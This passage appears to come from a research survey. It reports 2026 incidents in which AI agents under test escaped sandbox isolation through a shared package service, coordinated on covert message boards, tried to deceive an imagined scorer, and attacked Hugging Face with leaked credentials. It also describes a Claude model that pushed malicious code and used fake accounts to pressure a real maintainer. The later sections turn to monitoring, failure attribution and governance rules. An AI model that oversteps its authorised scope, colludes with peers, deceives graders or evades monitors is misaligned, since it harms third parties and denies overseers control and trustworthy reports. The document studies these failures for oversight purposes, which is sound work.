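Investigators did have the agents' private logs for a much larger episode. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to contact each other and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode from about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

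### A package service becomes a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to keep it away from the internet and the other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so they all had access to one internal package service, which did not separate one user's activity from another's. The service was therefore shared context, which OpenAI had not intended.

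Agents had already used the service to leave each other messages during training. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the service. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and removed the shared credentials from new runs. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names, which required only the basic permission to install packages.

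The main board began that night with an agent's request for ideas. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the data it had to retrieve. It had noticed traces of other agents in the service but did not know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. Since the two boards arose separately within a day, removing either one would probably not have stopped the agents from communicating for long.

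Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many posts were so compressed that an outsider could hardly read them, but agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to generate the answers that the test expected. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. As with the contact list in the AI Village, many agents spent days on a problem that did not exist, looking for ways to deceive the imagined check. This work led to the attack on Hugging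 Face, where agents hoped to find clues about how the scoring worked.

### How one agent came to assign work

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so it could keep working longer. The founder sent it a file of notes on what the agents had found and which projects were under way. The new agent wrote in its reasoning that it should set up a way to delegate and "not own everything", then began assigning work to others.

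Nobody had made the agent an orchestrator, but other agents accepted its assignments and often passed parts of them on. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with it. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents that received one could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

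Training may explain why agents took orders from a stranger. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. The model receives both the tool's instructions and the board's assignments as text, even though the instructions normally trace back to a principal and the assignments did not.

The coordinating agent also told some agents to recruit others whose budgets had nearly run out. The recruits were to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but produce information for everyone else. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to postpone. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". The recruit wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead.

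The agents developed rules for working together, such as posting "HOLD" or "VETO" to tell others to stop. These rules often worked, though one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead with a risky plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that any person had authorised them.

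By 11 July this coordinator's share of assignments had fallen to about 5%, and other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Finding and stopping the most influential agent on 9 July might therefore have only delayed the attack.

### What agents wrote about peers and ethics

On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face login credentials publicly visible online and shared them with the other agents. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and another agent confirmed the method. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join in. About 700 took part altogether, and they reached private data and source code.

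Most of the activity ended when a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, but could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

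Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent decided to stay out of the attack. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use, and asked for consent on the board. A third agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The vetoing agent's name on the board suggests that it was the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. A tester who had seen only the veto would have been badly misled about that agent.

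A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did so. Some agents reported their concerns to the board instead. One agent found credentials for a cloud computing service and reasoned that it was free to try them because nobody had posted a HOLD. It treated the other agents' silence as permission, which only a principal could have given.

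The evidence for who wrote each message is stronger than the evidence for why. Wijk and colleagues sampled 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent. To study the agents' motives, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. Instances of that model had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The researchers corrected several of its errors and expect that others remain.

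### Alerts and missed signals

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before July. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
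| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the package service unavailable; responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
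| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |

The responders on 27 June knew about the board, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or why it mattered when OpenAI was repairing the service on 5 and 6 July. As with the finance manager's missing approval in the chair order, the people deciding what to do next lacked a fact that others knew. The repairs closed known routes into the service, but agents could still write messages in it.

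The alert on 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI itself, not Hugging Face, which had locked the agents out six days earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it has since extended its monitoring.

The episode also shows a limit of controls that are meant to work however an agent behaves. Isolation is one such control, but these agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. An organisation that relies on a barrier still needs a realistic estimate of whether its agents could cross it, and agents that pool their discoveries may be able to cross a barrier that would stop each of them alone.

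### Did the board change the agents?

Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of 533 agents active on the board in the main period joined the attack, though some took part only briefly. These agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Among all 1,200 or so agents that used the board, about 58% joined, so at most about a third of the agents outside the group of 533 did. Some of these other agents had probably stopped before the attack or arrived too late for it. The figures therefore do not by themselves show that the board turned ordinary agents into attackers.

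The agents on the board were mostly those with hopeless tasks, so they were far from a random sample. OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents, and at most about 6% of them used the board. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with unsolved tasks often began looking for a way to cheat, which led them to the package service and then to the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when it let them reason longer.

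The choice of model mattered too. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have started many more instances of the research model, so these shares alone don't show which model was more likely to attack. A search for agents that had dealt with the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. If those numbers are roughly right, about 60% of the research model's instances on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30% of Sol's.

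The research model was in training while the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one of its training runs. Some of what now looks like the model's own disposition may therefore come from earlier contact between agents.

OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. In preliminary tests after the incident, it gave models the instructions and software it uses in its products, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold. This is another large effect of context that does not require peers.

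Influence and selection can be separated on paper. Let Y₁ mean that an agent attacks when it can reach the board, and Y₀ that it attacks when it can't. Let F be the agents that found the board and N those that never did. The difference between the two groups' attack rates is then

P(Y₁ | F) − P(Y₀ | N) = [P(Y₁ | F) − P(Y₀ | F)] + [P(Y₀ | F) − P(Y₀ | N)]

The first bracket is influence, or how much more often the agents that found the board attacked than they would have without it. The second is selection, or how much more often those agents would have attacked without the board than the agents that didn't find it. The investigations measured only P(Y₁ | F). Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that used the board, so they have no figure for P(Y₀ | N), and nobody can directly observe P(Y₀ | F), the rate at which the same agents would have attacked without it. If P(Y₁ | F) is 90% and half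 of these agents would have attacked somebody's systems without the board, influence accounts for 40 percentage points. If only 5% would have, it accounts for 85.

There is some evidence that individual agents would have overreached considerably on their own. On 13 May, an agent used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to search for a missing file. This was far less serious than taking over a company's servers, but it was a similar kind of overreach, and OpenAI's account mentions no help from other agents.

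On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after an agent confirmed that the method worked. This timing is evidence of influence. If the agents were largely the same before and after, differences in who found the board can't explain most of the rise. It looks like a threshold cascade, but agents that all wanted a way to cheat might adopt a promising method at once, regardless of how many others had adopted it.

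The agents' stated reasons fit that simpler explanation fairly well. An analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels and nobody checked them carefully, and an agent may leave an influence out of its written reasoning. Still, the results suggest that the board mattered most because it supplied credentials and methods that few agents would have found alone.

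The experiments in which an agent risked its own task are harder to explain by selection. An agent with no peers has no reason to end its run early so that others can learn from it. In these cases, contact with peers seems to have changed what agents were willing to do as well as what they could do.

An experiment could measure the influence properly. Researchers would run many groups of agents in sealed copies of the test, with the same model, tasks, budgets and safeguards. Agents in half of the groups, chosen at random, could read each other's messages in the package service, and the rest couldn't. The researchers would then compare all the agents in both halves, including those that never looked for a board, because comparing only the agents that found one would reintroduce selection bias. To separate the effect of useful information from that of peer pressure, a third set of groups could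 see the technical findings but no assignments or signs of how many others had joined.

The experiment needs many groups because agents on the same board influence each other. For this purpose, the July incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200.

OpenAI could make an easier comparison with the records it already has. It could match agents that had the same model, task and budget and had already begun looking for a way to cheat, then compare those that found the board in the next hour with those that did not. Several agents had identical tasks, which would help with the matching. Some bias would remain, since an agent that searches more persistently probably finds the board sooner.

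The answer would affect how organisations test agents. If selection explains most of the attack, testing single agents on impossible tasks with plenty of time would have revealed most of the danger. If influence explains most of it, those tests would have looked reassuring, and only testing agents in a group would have shown the problem.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

Later the same month, agents in AISI's own cyber tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI's incident report, which Willison (2026) quotes, covers 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July and records 19 such instances. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

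Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines Claude Mythos 5, which took such actions in nine of 43 runs. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off. In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. According to Out-Law, AISI had never seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person without prompting.

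Impossible tasks are a less convincing explanation here than at OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* describes cases where an agent went straight to a harmful method even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* also describes an agent that tried to contact agents in other runs, leaving them access to an account and written instructions for coordinating with it. This does not prove that another agent followed the instructions, but if any did, the 43 runs were not fully independent, and the nine with unsanctioned actions may not represent nine separate decisions. The attempt also suggests that leaving notes for unknown peers is not limited to one company's research model.

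### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. AISI rebuilt the situation in simulation, which let its researchers keep the task the same and change what the model knew without exposing anyone to a real attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought its targets were fictional. According to iTnews, the agent in the original incident had judged the code-sharing site GitHub to be real but treated the developers on it as part of the test. In the replays, the model's stated reasons for thinking its targets were simulated did not support that conclusion.

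AISI (2026) found that correcting this belief did not reduce the attacks, which suggests that the belief was not driving them. The model attacked just as often when the researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that the attack would be harmful.

This has at least two possible explanations. The model may not have believed the researchers, since a simulated test could easily include a line saying that everyone in it is real. Or it may have accepted that the person was real and attacked anyway, in which case its remarks about simulation were more an excuse than a reason. The separate answers are only weak evidence for the second explanation, because a model may accept a description when answering a question about it but doubt the same description while working on a task.

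On either reading, the model's opinion of the attack was a poor predictor of whether it would carry one out, as personality questionnaires were of other models' behaviour. Similarly, a purchasing agent might answer correctly every time the office asked about its spending limit and still place an order that exceeded it.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it believes the situation is simulated. This seems right for the July incident, where the model's belief was wrong and a real maintainer received the malicious code. The recommendation is harder to apply to the replays, where the people were simulated. Comparing the replays is more informative than looking at the attack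 rate in any one of them, because the people were simulated in every version.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the decline. Separating the two explanations would require varying how much the situation seems like a test while keeping the model the same.

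Replays that run the same agents with and without the board could also supply the comparison missing from the Hugging Face investigation. Outside researchers can't do this with the model behind most of that attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it even while at OpenAI, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Outside researchers could try the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer of its instances seem to have taken part in the attack, so the result might not carry over.

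## Evidence on monitoring interacting agents

People monitor agents to find problems while they can still stop them, whereas investigations and replays explain an incident after it has ended. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs but did not connect them. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can use its actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. With many agents, monitorability also depends on how much of that evidence an overseer combines.

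### Four ordinary logs

An overseer can monitor agents at three levels. The narrowest is one agent's actions and written reasoning. The next is the messages and files that pass between agents. The widest is the state of the whole system, such as total spending, the number of agents running or the goods on order.

Suppose the office needs forty chairs for its move and has started a second purchasing instance to help.

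| Agent | What its log shows | Why it looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| First purchasing instance | It orders forty chairs from supplier A for £4,800 | The order is under the £5,000 limit |
| Scheduling agent | It learns that supplier A has postponed the delivery and deletes the old date from the calendar | The old date was wrong |
| Second purchasing instance | It finds no chairs in the calendar and orders forty from supplier B for £4,700 | The order is under the limit, and the move requires chairs |
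| Finance agent | It pays both invoices | Each invoice matches an order, and the budget covers both |

The office has now bought eighty chairs for £9,500. A reviewer who read the four logs separately would probably approve each one. Comparing the number of chairs on order with the number needed would immediately reveal the error, but not its cause. To find the cause, the reviewer would need a record of who changed the calendar and who read it. More generally, monitoring agents one at a time can miss harm that results from their combined actions.

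Counting the chairs works however the agents behave, if someone has specified how many the office needs. An alarm that compares an agent with its own past behaviour is useful only if that behaviour is normally stable. It probably wouldn't have gone off here, because none of the agents did anything unusual.

### Naming the agent and the step

After finding a fault, an overseer needs to find where it began. In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling its 184 failure logs, which come from 127 multi-agent systems.

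The experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

In 2025, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for naming the step where the error occurred. Results have since improved considerably. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built EMFA, a method that traces how errors spread. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted newer models to find the error. The table gives the random baseline and EMFA result from Liao and colleagues,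 and the results for the three strongest models that Zheng and colleagues prompted.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

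The last three rows are not strictly comparable with EMFA's. Judging by the percentages, Zheng and colleagues used only about half of the logs, and their long logs averaged 29 steps, compared with over 40 in the full set. With so few long logs, a difference of three points may reflect a single case.

Short logs look easier partly because there are fewer steps to choose from. EMFA beats random guessing by 31 points on short logs and by 29 on long ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can also score well if the labelled steps tend to appear in similar places in the logs, so the paper measures how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

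These tools can already help an investigator decide which agent to look at first. But on long logs, even the best tool identifies the correct step only 39% of the time, so an investigator who relied on it would start in the wrong place more often than not.

### Why the answer can be wrong

Some logs omit information that an investigator needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that developers could not reliably resolve at least 21% of the Who&When cases because the logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. They collected 220 failed runs with fuller records, then removed parts of the records to see how much worse a model's answers became.

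| Record given to the model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Letting the model rerun the system from suspicious steps raised its step score further, to 33%. In these tests the model was also given the correct answer to the original task, which an office often wouldn't have. Without that answer, its step score on the full record fell from 30% to 26%. Recording inputs would have helped in the chair example, because the second purchasing instance's output was just an order, while its input included a calendar with no delivery on it.

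Later symptoms can hide the cause of a failure, even in a complete record. Liao and colleagues point out that a failed run may contain mistakes that other agents corrected, as well as steps that only repeated an earlier error. EMFA starts where the failure becomes visible. A model builds an interaction graph, which shows which steps used the output of earlier ones, and the method traces it backwards to find steps that could have contributed to the failure. The model then works forwards, marking where an error entered, spread or disappeared, and looks for loops in which agents repeat work without progress. Finally, it selects up to four suspect steps and judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed.

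When the model picked its suspects directly, without the graph or the search for loops, its step score fell from 33% to 19% on long logs and from 50% to 29% on short ones. However, EMFA named the agent less accurately on some longer logs, possibly because those failures did not fit the patterns it looks for. *CoLFA* (2026) finds that methods which search for suspects and verify them take more computing than a single reading of the log, for fairly limited gains in accuracy.

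Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may have more of the information needed to find the decisive step than their answers show. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify that step. With a small model, Qwen 7B, the probe was right on 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right on at most 14%. But they trained the probe on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where the labelled steps usually occur.

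In other cases, no single step was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* had three experts independently review 289 logs and mark every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The paper argues that benchmarks have understated how well models identify these steps because they accept only one answer. When it asked models for several answers and ranked the suspicious steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on long logs, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. A combination of models from different companies scored 0.50.

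How much experts disagree also depends on what they have to decide. Chen and colleagues asked experts to name one step under a shared definition. Before any discussion, the experts' agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who share a definition can agree on a step even if it isn't the only cause.

It is hard to attribute the second order of chairs to one agent. The office would have avoided it if the scheduling agent had written "postponed" instead of deleting the date, or if the second purchasing instance had checked existing orders. The Who&When rule picks the earliest mistake, but someone must first decide whether deleting a wrong date was a mistake. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a later agent if it had the job of catching the error and missed it. Two careful benchmarks could therefore give different answers for the same run. If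 two separate errors would each have caused the failure, correcting only one would not have saved the run, so there may be no answer. In such cases, a list of places to intervene is more useful to an office than the name of one agent.

### How much people can review

Each expert in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* took about 31 minutes to label a long log, and the long logs averaged 33 steps. At that rate, one person would have needed about 670 hours to label the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face, many of which were far longer than 33 steps.

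Usually, a model reads every session and passes suspicious ones to people. Suppose agents complete 10,000 sessions a day, ten of which contain a serious problem. A monitor that catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions will send reviewers nine real cases and about 100 false alarms. At 31 minutes each, these would take about 56 hours to review, or a working day for eight people.

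Only about one flag in twelve would point to a real problem, so tired reviewers could easily start dismissing flags without reading them properly. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. They might accept the monitor's explanation of a flagged session, or assume that an unflagged session is fine, in which case no person would see the tenth problem.

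Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which would show how often reviewers miss real ones. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 67% and 89%. But to test whether reviewers could find the duplicate chairs, the office would have to plant a fault that appears only when someone compares several logs. Researchers already test automated reviewers with planted errors. *BLADE* (2026), for example, tests its attribution method on a benchmark of both natural and injected failures.

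### Records that reviewers can join

Checking every pair of logs quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Four agents make six pairs, but the 27 agents in the AI Village make 351. An interaction graph narrows the search to agents that used each other's work. In the office, it would link the scheduling agent to the second purchasing instance through the calendar, even though they never exchanged a message.

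Structured handoffs also make gaps in a record easier to see. *Dittany* (2026) uses a similar idea to repair work in progress. It compares the results and conditions that a task requires with what the agents have produced so far. If a planned step can still supply a missing result, it waits for that step or schedules it; otherwise it changes the plan. If the requirement had been "forty chairs on order", this check would have shown that it was already met before the second purchase.

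A provenance mark is a label that records where information came from. With one, the calendar entry could have read "postponed, according to supplier A's email, entered by the scheduling agent". The mark should also record whether anyone has confirmed the information. The agent's name is only as reliable as the identity system behind it. A similar mark on the AI Village's empty contact list might have saved the agents days of searching.

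The evidence for these measures is uneven.

| Measure | Measured benefit | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Recording agents' inputs | Chen and colleagues: correct step rose from 19% to 30% | Keeping full records for debugging |
| Interaction graph, with a search for loops | Liao and colleagues: correct step on long logs rose from 19% to 33% | Finding faults while agents are still working |
| Structured handoffs | Sun and colleagues: complete notes stopped the next agent from choosing a forbidden action | Reid and colleagues: making agents' work easier for people to follow |
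| Provenance marks | – | Reid and colleagues: separating verified facts from guesses |
| Planted errors | – | Reid and colleagues: checking whether human reviewers are paying attention |

The measured benefits come from benchmarks and artificial tasks. The first two rows concern diagnosis after a known failure, which is easier than noticing a problem among thousands of ordinary sessions.

### What OpenAI now monitors

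OpenAI monitored some of its agents before the July attack. In March 2026, it described a system that reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The model GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' actions and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people.

The company's current system has more stages. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, it lists them as:

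- probes that read a model's internal activity
- a model that reviews what agents do
- an investigative agent
- an automated investigation
- a response by people.

OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every trial-and-error training run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, so that responders can step in before an incident escalates. This coverage matters because the message boards arose in training and evaluation, not in ordinary use by employees. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. The simulated attacks work like planted errors, because the testers know what the monitors should find.

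These five stages describe how closely OpenAI examines suspicious activity, not how many agents it examines together. All five could still miss a fault like the duplicate chairs if OpenAI applied them to one session at a time. Recorded incidents involving many agents, such as the July attack, would be a good test of whether the system connects those agents.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside alignment training, sandboxes and software that blocks actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists monitoring in training and internal deployment as one way to measure a model's behaviour, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

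### Less reasoning to read

Much of this monitoring relies on agents writing down their reasoning, and UK AISI expects that written reasoning to become less informative. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of this weakening had happened faster than they expected.

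One reason is that models can do more without writing out their working. AISI gave them maths problems and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written steps, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed at most about six minutes. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would see little of how the model reached such an answer.

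Recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to. Some models also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which makes it harder to judge a monitor by its test results.

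AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. For groups of agents, the loss makes the other two levels more important. Messages between agents only partly make up for it, since many posts on the July message board were so compressed that outsiders could hardly read them. Checks on the system's state depend least on what agents write, provided the data come from a source the agents can't edit. The office could count its chairs from the suppliers' order confirmations, even if none of its agents explained why it placed an order.

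## Trials of rules for the whole system

Through monitoring, the office could learn that it has eighty chairs on order, but someone would still have to decide what to do about them. People can make such decisions in advance by setting rules for the whole system. The most direct way to test these rules is to keep the agents the same, change the rules and compare the results. Two 2026 studies did this, one with simulated governments and the other with a simulated market.

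### Three governments and six models

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave agents the roles of government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament. A "game master" passed on their messages, decided how their actions turned out and updated the shared record of events. The researchers compared three ways of dividing authority, which they describe as stylised templates and not models of real countries:

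- communist: 21 agents, with power concentrated in a General Secretary, a Politburo and a central planning authority
- socialist: 23 agents, including an elected government and parliament, a constitutional court and a national labour council
- federal: 28 agents, divided among a president, a congress, courts and independent agencies.

Gemini 3 Flash then read each transcript in segments, looking for abuse of public power for private benefit. It rated each segment from 0 to 5 on four points, which the researchers combined:

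score = 0.30 × abuse of power + 0.25 × private benefit + 0.25 × concealment + 0.20 × scale of harm

A run counted as a governance failure if Gemini flagged at least one segment with a score of 3 or more and a confidence of 70 or more out of 100. The table gives the share of runs that failed. The numbers after "Qwen3.5" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
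|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the regime matters more than the model, except for models that fail almost every time. They don't report how much of the variation comes from each, but a standard sum-of-squares calculation on their published rates gives an estimate. "Severe corruption" covers only direct abuses, such as bribery or theft, rated at least 4 out of 5 for severity.

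| Outcome and models | Due to regime | Due to model | Particular combinations and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure, GPT-5 mini and Claude only | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Any failure, all six models | 13% | 63% | 25% |
| Severe corruption, all six models | 6% | 81% | 12% |

The conclusion therefore holds for GPT-5 mini and Claude but not for the whole set. Each cell had only 8 to 12 runs, so the failure rate in any one cell is very uncertain. Even so, across both models, 4 of 20 socialist runs and 17 of 22 federal runs failed, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

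It is less clear which feature of the socialist template helped. The researchers credit distributed authority and collective oversight, but the federal template also divides power and includes an audit office, and Claude did worst under it. The models that failed in every run were small, and Claude, which is much more capable, failed least. This does not fit well with the researchers' suggestion that a capable enough model can overwhelm any regime.

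The scoring may also exaggerate failure. When people checked 200 segments, 18% of Gemini's flags were wrong, and it had missed 26% of the corrupt segments. The researchers infer that their failure rates are slightly too low. But a run averages about 156 segments and fails on a single flag. If Gemini wrongly flagged only 0.5% of clean segments, about 54% of clean runs would count as failures. Comparisons between regimes are more reliable than the rates, though transcripts differed in length. The researchers write that light safeguards reduced the risk in some settings, but they report no results for them.

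### Rules with an "or else"

The government templates changed who held which role. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose attaching fixed consequences to what agents do, using software outside the models. They borrow a distinction from political science. A norm states who must do what and when, while a rule adds an "or else". A prompt that forbids price-fixing is only a norm, so obedience depends on the agent's disposition. Their system adds the consequence in five steps:

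1. The designers publish a manifest, a file that lists the forbidden conduct, the standings an agent can have (such as active, warned, fined or suspended) and what moves it from one to another.
2. The agents choose their own actions, and nobody rewrites them.
3. A monitoring program, the Oracle, compares public data with the manifest and opens a case when it finds signs of a violation.
4. An enforcement program, the Controller, applies the sanction that the manifest prescribes and records it in a permanent log.
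5. An agent that then behaves well for a set period regains its standing.

A penalty deters a profit-seeking agent if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the system catches the violation, S is the size of the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns a firm an extra £500 and the Oracle catches it one time in four, the sanction must be at least £2,000.

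This method requires agents to be disposed to respond to penalties, but not to be honest. A payment system that rejects unapproved orders doesn't depend on how agents respond to penalties. Some of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face gave up their own tasks to produce information for others, and a fine might not have stopped them.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that their approach scales better than checking agents against each other. With a hundred agents, designers can check one manifest and then track a hundred standings, instead of checking 4,950 pairs. But designers would have to check the manifest again if a larger group made collusion more profitable or harder to detect. The Oracle would also have to compare agents with each other to detect collusion.

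### One market under three regimes

A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested the system on a market with two firms and two products. An agent ran each firm and decided how much of each product to make. The more the two firms made in total, the lower the price.

The firms could collude without exchanging a message if each left one product to the other. Some specialisation is normal, however, when each firm can make one product more cheaply. In the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that this experiment replicates, ordinary competition would give the cheaper producer about 64% of a product's sales, but the agents often settled on about 94%. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares:

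HHI = s₁² + s₂²

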